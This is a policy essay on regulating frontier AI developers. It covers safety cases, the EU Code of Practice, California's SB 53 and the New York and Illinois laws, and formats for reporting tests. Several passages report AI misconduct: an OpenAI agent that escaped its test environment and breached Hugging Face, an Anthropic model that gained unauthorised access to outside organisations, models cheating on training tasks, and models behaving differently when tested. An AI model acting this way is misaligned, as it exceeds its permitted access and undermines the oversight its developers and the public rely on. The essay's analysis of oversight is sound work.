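One argument for flexibility is that developers know more than regulators about their own models. Coglianese and Lazer make much the same assumption, but add that firms have little reason to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them choose how to draw out a model's abilities and which safeguards to try, but not to let them decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is not a technical question. Their knowledge also supports requiring all developers to share what they know with the regulator, including their scenarios for how harm could happen and the results that surprised them.

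That duty helps only if the regulator can understand the material. US meat inspectors had access to every plant's plan, but a 2002 government review found that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate one. An AI regulator could easily end up with risk models it can't evaluate.

Another argument for leaving developers room is that the science is unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risks, and sort the open problems in managing them into three types: experts disagree about the science, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or experts agree on what to do but companies do it badly or not at all. Only scientific disagreement gives a regulator a strong reason to let developers choose their own methods. Where the problem is poor implementation, a common rule would sacrifice little knowledge, because experts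 already agree on the method.

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in five American proposals for governing AI, from OpenAI, academics, civil society groups, California legislators and members of Congress. Most relied on skilled staff and on processes and frameworks for managing AI, but the proposals did not agree on which techniques best reduce the risks. Five proposals are a small sample, and the paper does not present them as representative. Still, the pattern suggests that lawmakers could standardize the steps of risk management well before they could agree on the techniques.

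Developers should also keep common records because the science is unsettled. If five companies test for the same danger in five ways, researchers can learn which works best only if each company records what it did in enough detail to compare. A regulator could let each company choose its own method and still ask all of them to state how many hours testers spent, what tools the model had and how a human expert performed on the same tasks.

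Opponents of fixed rules also point out that tests become less useful over time. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that gives a model real bug reports from open-source software projects and checks each repair by running tests the model cannot see. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, after people had screened the problems for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

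These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose a law from 2024 had required stronger safeguards for any model that scored 60%. A model that had memorised some answers might have reached 60% without much skill, while a better programmer might have scored lower because the checks rejected its correct work. Memorised answers cause false alarms when a test measures danger, but they can cause false reassurance when it measures safeguards. For example, a model trained on a published list of forbidden requests might refuse them all but answer the same requests when they are reworded.

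Tests become less informative over time, which is a strong reason not to name one in a statute but a much weaker reason to let each company choose its tests alone. Private tests have the same problem, and outsiders are less likely to notice it. Regulators could instead set common rules for maintaining tests. They could require testers to keep some questions secret, audit the answers, set a date for reviewing each test, and run the old and new tests side by side on at least one model before dropping the old one. Readers could then see how a score of 60% on the old test translates to the new one. Two companies can also share a definition of "severe cyber risk" through several generations of tests, because the definition doesn't depend on any one test.

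### How much detail "trust but verify" needs

California's approach tries to preserve developers' freedom while checking how they use it. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to advise on AI policy. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended the principle of "trust but verify". The state would rely on companies' expertise but require them to publish information about their systems, and others would check their statements. Outside evaluators would be legally protected when testing models, whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm after release.

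Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, partly because the industry had not settled on its own norms for transparency. They did not intend "trust" to mean that companies should also decide what to tell people. They also warned that early choices can fix the direction of policy for a long time. This warning applies equally to a bad common test and a vague duty that companies get used to.

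*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains how SB 53 follows this reasoning. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies choose, document and disclose their practices produces evidence for better laws later. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second elaborates an idea that its writers already favoured. Even so, Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. Without that capacity, the state could verify little of what companies disclose.

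Singer and colleagues say several choices will shape California's approach for years, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be. An older Massachusetts law asks factories to show "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors cannot enforce such loose wording consistently, and that some may read it in the firms' favour. But if the regulator specifies everything, firms lose the freedom to adapt to their own conditions, which was the reason for choosing a management-based rule.

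The US Environmental Protection Agency requires chemical plants to have clear written steps for certain situations, including startup, normal operation, emergency shutdown and restarting after a shutdown, but it lets each plant write the steps. A rule for AI frameworks could do the same for starting a large training run, a test result close to a threshold, a serious alarm from a monitoring system, an emergency halt, and resuming work afterwards. OpenAI paused training in August 2026. If it had already published its conditions for resuming, outsiders could have checked its decisions against them.

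A list of situations makes frameworks more complete, but a company could still fill each heading with weak measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a federal law that would hold every published framework to minimum standards defining what is adequate, with independent checks on whether companies meet them. This would fix the main weakness of a purely procedural duty, but it would also require the government to know what adequate protection is. The government may be able to define that for the security of model weights, but not yet for the control of a model that is better at software than its supervisors.

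Companies will probably write one document to satisfy several governments, just as US chemical plants could write one plan for two federal agencies after the agencies coordinated their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it draws on emerging standards, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But Ziosi and colleagues list ISO 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. A company that cites a recognised standard can therefore sound firmly committed while specifying little about how it will handle a frontier model.

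### How a safety case works

A safety case lets the developer choose its methods but requires an explanation of why those methods are enough. The developer starts with a claim, builds an argument for it, supports each step with evidence and states the remaining doubts.

The developer of the coding model that scored well on a hacking test might claim that, for the next six months, releasing it to paying customers will not make it meaningfully easier for criminals to break into large companies. A useful claim names the model, the use, the period and the harm, because a claim like "our model is safe" is too vague to disprove.

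The developer breaks the claim into parts and argues for each. Criminals could misuse the model through the developer's service, or steal the weights and run the model themselves. The developer has to show that it has blocked both routes and that it hasn't missed a third. For the first route, it might argue that filters stop most harmful requests and that staff will catch and ban users who get past the filters before they can finish an attack.

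Each step then needs supporting evidence. Suppose outside experts spent 500 hours trying to get past the filters and succeeded twice, and staff caught both attempts within an hour. That supports the argument about misuse but not the one about theft, which needs its own evidence, such as the results of a simulated break-in. A reader can find unsupported steps by following the links between the steps and the evidence.

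Finally, the developer lists its doubts about the claim. For example, the experts may have been less patient than real criminals, attackers might split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, or the model might behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. For each doubt, the developer should say how much it matters and what finding would make it withdraw the claim. An auditor may find this part the most useful, because it shows where to look first.

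Two companies can support the same safety claim in different ways, one with strong filters and the other by selling only to customers it has checked. Readers can verify each safety case by examining its argument, but they will struggle to say which case is stronger. A regulator could make the cases easier to compare by specifying the claim that every developer must defend and the routes to harm that each must address, while letting developers choose their own arguments and evidence.

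OpenAI moved towards this approach in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The guidelines also call for the safety argument to be made earlier, because a safety case for release comes too late if a model breaks out of its test environment during training.

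Bu Shuqing's report for the news site Wallstreetcn describes what OpenAI wants the documents to cover. The training team must explain how it keeps bad behaviour from developing, for instance by repairing tasks that a model can win by cheating. It must show that the isolated environments where the model works are secure, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. It must also monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

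The guidelines also require people inside the company to challenge the safety case. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. The public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

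### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case can miss a fatal danger even in aviation, one of the fields whose rigour OpenAI hopes to approach. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger of fuel leaking close to a very hot pipe.

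The people who prepared the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for over 30 years. They set out to document this, and the work became what Haddon-Cave called a "tickbox" exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was done. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without checking the work properly. Every part of a safety case existed on paper, including the independent review. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who run the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

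Some of OpenAI's guidelines address these failures. Whoever writes a dissent report has the job of assuming that the safety case is wrong. The senior leader in charge of a training run is personally responsible for its safety case, and performance reviews take safety into account, so the company cannot easily hand the document to a contractor and forget it. The automatic pause does not depend on anyone's opinion of the safety case, and an auditor could check the logs to see whether it worked.

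But the person writing the dissent report and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and they need to feel free to object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that OpenAI fired them abruptly and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. The three give one side of a dispute and acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right that staff are afraid, dissent reports could still arrive on time but leave out the most serious objections.

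A regulator would learn more about this by reading the objections and finding out what the training team did about them. It could not discover this just by checking that each safety case has a dissent report attached. If a company has run twenty large training runs and no objection has ever delayed one or changed its safeguards, an auditor should interview the people who wrote the reports, without their managers present.

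## What the EU code and the US state laws make common

The EU and three American states now have management-based rules for frontier developers, but they require different things. The EU's Code of Practice sets out the steps a company should follow, from listing the dangers of a planned model to deciding whether to release it, and requires the company to give the regulator a detailed account of these steps. California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish how they manage risk and then follow what they published. The EU's AI Office therefore receives more information about each model than anyone in California does, but SB 53 guarantees the public more information than the Code does.

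### The Code, from framework to release

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. A company that signs the chapter makes ten commitments, the first of which concerns its safety framework.

In the framework, the company must state when it will run quick tests during a model's life, how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The company chooses the test points, the levels and the safeguards. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business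 days of approving it. If four companies expect their models to reach a dangerous level of hacking ability in the same half-year, the AI Office can see this from their forecasts, even if none of them has told the public.

For risk identification, the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is built around three fields, none of which is manipulation, so a signatory with a similar framework would have to add it. Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios of how each risk could cause harm, though they decide how many to write and in how much detail.

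The Code sets standards for the tests signatories use in risk analysis but doesn't require any particular test. Testers must try at least as hard as the attackers in the company's scenarios would, and must give the model the kinds of tools that customers are likely to give it. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

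These standards should make it harder for a company to present a half-hearted test as a serious one, but they help less with comparing risks across companies. A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but may express the result in words or numbers. If one company reported a "moderate" cyber risk and another reported a 2% yearly chance of €500 million in damage, nobody could tell which risk was larger.

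A signatory sets its own limit for acceptable risk and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks to be within that limit. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or attackers get around its safeguards.

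The word "measurable" could require companies to be more precise. A threshold such as "significantly help" may not qualify as measurable without a further indicator, although the Code doesn't specify how exact the measurement must be. The Code also has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, but a company could try to include a comparison with its rivals in its criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the justification was good enough.

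The rules on safeguards are loose for misuse and fairly strict for theft. A signatory can choose its misuse safeguards from examples such as filters, refusal training and gradual release, as long as they hold up against people trying to defeat them. It must protect the weights from theft by insiders and by outside groups as capable as about ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and good equipment. Samwald and colleagues list measures for this, including a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption and background checks on staff. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but has to explain the replacement to the AI Office. A model is exempt from the security rules if a more capable one is already free to download.

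The signatory puts all of this in its model report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation fail, so it contains much of what a safety case would. It must also give every test result relevant to the risks, with the methods and scoring, and describe the limits of the safeguards and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The developer that published a single score of 42% on its own hacking test would have to give the AI Office the tasks, the conditions and, where possible, human results.

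Signatories must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a software fault spoiled 30% of the attempts and made the model look weaker than it was, five samples would include at least one spoiled attempt about 83% of the time. If the fault spoiled only 5%, the chance would fall to about 23%, so the AI Office would often need to use its right to ask for more samples.

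Companies must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Code does not give the Office a set period to object before release. The Office can also request other records that the Code requires companies to keep, such as a detailed description of the model's architecture.

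The public receives much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive material. A reader might learn that a company judged its cyber risk acceptable without seeing the scenarios, the safety margin or the samples. The Code partly compensates by requiring signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This access lets outsiders check some claims about a model's behaviour, but not claims about what happened inside the company.

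### Who is responsible under Measure 8.1

Under the eighth commitment, Measure 8.1 requires every signatory to assign four responsibilities for this work among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The measure also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient if the arrangement suits the level of risk.

| Responsibility | The job | Who does it in the presumed arrangement |
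|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and carry out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
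| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

Suppose the coding model from the earlier example is close to its cyber threshold, and the head of research wants to release it with a new filter. As the owner, the head of research knows the model well and must manage the risk, but also has a product to deliver. The chief risk officer's staff assess the filter themselves and conclude that skilled attackers could get past it. The board committee can look at both assessments. The head of internal audit separately checks whether the tests took place as described and whether the risk officer's staff saw all the results.

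Each signatory must assign all four responsibilities, but it can choose a different arrangement. A small developer might give oversight to one board member, which the Code explicitly allows. A large developer that left its head of research in charge of both ownership and monitoring would lose the presumption and would have to show that its arrangement was suitable on other grounds. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for each role. A chief risk officer, for example, needs computing time to run the tests used in monitoring.

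Measure 8.1 could change more at these companies than most other parts of the Code, because the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded often lacked a dedicated risk officer or internal audit. Job titles alone will not show whether a company has fixed this. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would fit the monitoring role in the presumed arrangement only if the officer does not also run research or products.

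The AI Office can see how a company has assigned the roles because the framework must describe it. The public might find only a line about it in a summary. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identified Measure 8.1 as the part of the commitment that most needed clarification and provided a detailed checklist. That should make companies' arrangements easier to compare. But a company could fill every role on the list and still ignore its risk officer, much as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had an independent adviser who did not check the work properly.

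### Complying without signing

Companies don't have to sign the Code. Its chairs call it a voluntary tool that gives "a way of complying" with the AI Act, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The duties come from Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting these duties.

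The company could do this by mapping its own documents onto the duties. For example, it might replace the Code's risk tiers with a single numerical limit on expected harm, and explain how it calculates the harm and why the limit is low enough. The company would have more freedom but would have to explain more, and the AI Office would have to judge an unfamiliar method with less help from other companies' reports.

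In practice, the Code may also influence companies that don't sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to sign or to comply with the Code's three chapters "another way". The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and it allows signatories to use new methods that work at least as well as the usual ones.

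### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Unlike the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, these criteria do not depend on what the model can do. A company with $400 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework.

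The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

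California's list of risks is narrower than the EU's. Suppose criminals direct the coding model at every stage of an attack that causes $2 billion in damage. The EU's definition of cyber risk covers this kind of help, but California's cyberattack clause does not seem to, because humans were supervising the model. California's list also omits manipulation. One framework can satisfy both governments, but a company that wrote its framework only for California could leave out some risks that the EU requires it to assess.

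A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting and assessing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
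- protecting unreleased weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the process internally
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models

The last subject is a useful addition because companies often use a model before the public knows it exists. But the law does not specify a good approach to any of the ten subjects.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The report can be part of the developer's usual system card. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A company may redact trade secrets and material that could harm security or public safety, but it must describe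 what it removed and why, as far as possible, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries, along with incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, are exempt from California's public records law. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Legislators made them confidential while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

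California's penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about its compliance. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

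### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws are very similar to California's in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The main difference is that only Illinois requires annual independent audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards.

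Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, but it has not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that Illinois, like California, places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

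Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have created a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to a growing patchwork of state rules. For safety frameworks, Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer to the truth, since a developer can probably reuse most of its California framework in the other two states. The audits will still add work, and they may make developers more careful about what they promise, because auditors will check whether they keep those promises.

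### The regimes side by side

The table compares what the rules make common and what outsiders can learn as a result. The EU column describes what signatories of the Code agree to do.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definitions** | Four risks that every signatory must assess | One definition of catastrophic risk, with numerical limits | Similar to California |
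| **Process steps** | A full sequence from identifying risks to deciding on release | Ten subjects to describe, with the approach left to the developer | Similar, plus a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| **Report formats** | Detailed required contents for frameworks and model reports | A short list of contents, mostly summaries | Similar to California |
| **Tests** | No named tests, but standards for running them | None | Similar to California |
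| **Thresholds** | Measurable tiers that each provider sets | Thresholds that each developer sets | Similar to California |
| **Disclosure** | Nearly everything to the AI Office, and summaries to the public where necessary | Frameworks and risk summaries to the public, internal-use summaries to the state | Similar to California |
| **Comparability** | Good for methods and roles, poor for levels of risk | Good for which subjects a company covers, poor for results | Similar to California |
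| **Verifiability** | The AI Office can demand records and test models | Penalties for false statements, and protected whistleblowers | Similar, plus audits against each company's own framework in Illinois |

None of these regimes specifies which test to use or what level of capability requires stronger safeguards, so two models with the same abilities can still be treated differently. The EU code does the most to standardize process steps and report contents, but only the AI Office can make full use of them.

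### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and obtain access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to Gao Ya's 2026 report for the news site Yicai. It can also have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can evaluate a model before release, so it does not have to wait for the model report if it already has reason to worry.

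The Office used the first of these powers on 24 August, when it sent providers a "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, the Office expected companies to have worked out whether the rules on general-purpose models and systemic risk applied to them, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received the requests and that a company can be fined for a misleading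 answer.

The EU AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the Office sent requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

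This is an early sign that the power to ask questions gives a regulator more than voluntary disclosure does, because the AI Office can ask about whatever a company left out of a blog post. The public may never see the answers, because EU law treats much of what companies send the Office as confidential. The Office's authority in this case is also uncertain, since legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

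The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each provider that received a request, although not every provider has a model with systemic risk. If ten developers each submitted two model reports a year, with tests for all four listed risks, the unit would have 80 sets of results to review, and some would need experts in virology or computer security. Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

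California's law gives the state fewer ways to investigate. It gives no agency the power to test a model, and the attorney general must go to court to obtain a penalty. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general on whistleblowers' reports. Both reports will combine information from several companies and leave out their names, so readers may see that a problem is common without learning which companies have it. The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which companies the law covers.

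### Publication without a test of adequacy

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it requires companies to publish a framework but does not require the framework to be good. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the law similarly in its analysis, writing that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently satisfy the section on third parties by saying that it does not use any.

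The Legislature seems to have wanted more than the law requires. It wrote, as one of its reasons for passing the law, that existing company reports were not consistent enough and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law made reporting mandatory and standardised the list of subjects, but left each company to decide what to measure and how much detail to give. It encourages companies to follow industry best practice in their reports but does not require it.

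The law may also punish precise promises more than vague ones. Suppose one company promises 500 hours of outside testing for each model and completes 400. It has broken its framework and could pay a penalty. If a rival promises "appropriate" outside testing and completes 50 hours, the attorney general would find it much harder to prove a violation, although the rival did far less. A $1 million penalty may be too small to influence a large company's choice of words, but its lawyers will probably notice that vague promises carry less legal risk.

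Supporters reply with the "trust but verify" reasoning that the state does not yet know enough to define adequacy and will learn from what companies publish. The duty to publish can improve behaviour in the meantime, since several developers produced fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. The attorney general can also hold a company to the commitments it has published, which nobody could do when frameworks were voluntary.

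This reply is weakest for the theft of model weights. The EU's Code lets companies replace the listed protections with others that achieve the same objectives, so a government can set a minimum for security without dictating which technology companies use. California could do the same and leave the rest of its law as it is. For risks that nobody knows how to measure well, California could at least require each company to explain why it considers its safeguards sufficient, as the EU does. A weak explanation would still be legal, but outsiders would have something specific to criticise.

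## Common formats for test results, framework changes and incident reports

A law that lets developers choose their own methods depends on what those developers document. Outsiders use test results to judge how dangerous a model is, notices of framework changes to learn which promises a company has dropped, and incident reports to find out when precautions have failed.

### What a test result should include

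Suppose the coding model scored 42% on its developer's hacking test, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%. A reader needs to know what the tasks were, because finding planted bugs in short programs is much easier than breaking into a company's network. One sample task would show which of these the test involved.

The score also depends on the tools and effort that testers allow. A model with a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that scores 42% with one attempt per task is therefore far more capable than one that needs ten attempts to reach the same score.

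A human baseline also helps readers interpret the score. If professional hackers score 30% on the same tasks, a model's score of 42% is worrying even though it is below the 50% threshold. If first-year students score 90%, the threshold may be too low. Readers should also know why the company chose 50% and whether it did so before seeing the result.

Finally, the reader needs a measure of uncertainty. On a test with 100 tasks, a score of 42% has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 52%, which is roughly the range of scores the model might get on other tasks of the same kind. The threshold falls inside that range, so the score can't show that the model is below it. With 400 tasks, the range would narrow to about 37% to 47%. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the AI safety institute in Canada's industry department, recommends confidence intervals for almost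 all evaluations. It notes that a model scoring 87% on 100 questions may not be better than one scoring 83%.

After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned needs like these into *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard with 28 criteria. STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. A developer has to explain which threat a test relates to and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It must also describe the questions, the grading, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the human baseline.

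The last group of criteria concerns the company's conclusions. The report should state what findings would prove them wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements. These details would help an outsider judge whether the tests could have affected the company's decision, since a company that received its results the night before a launch probably gave them little thought.

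Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for an honest and complete description of a weak test, though the description would at least let experts see that the test was weak.

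### What companies leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because they were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion for at least one test. No report met any of the other seven. No report included a sample question, fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified a concrete finding that would overturn the company's conclusions.

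The companies also left out different things, and each could have improved its report by adding something a rival had included. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems with laboratory work on viruses. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

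Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the company's six results, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. The three reports came out before STREAM, so they show what companies reported without a common standard, and later reports may be better.

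The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most comprehensive measure of disclosure, scores companies on 100 kinds of information, including training data, energy use and risk evaluations. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

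Some of the drop comes from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several of them. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025, and the researchers had to gather the information on Anthropic and Mistral themselves. Some companies clearly disclosed less than before. For example, AI21 Labs revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

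The 2024 results are good evidence in favor of a common form. That year the researchers asked companies to fill in a report covering every indicator, and each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Companies were apparently willing to share much of what outsiders lacked if someone asked a specific question. But participation fell a year later, which suggests that a voluntary form can't be relied on.

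### How much of the testing to make common

A common format can also specify how testers work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published its first guidance on this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance recommends always scoring models' answers in the same way, but gives testers more flexibility in how they obtain them. If every tester had to use one prompt, a model that happened to respond badly to that prompt would look weaker than it is. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to the model and record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

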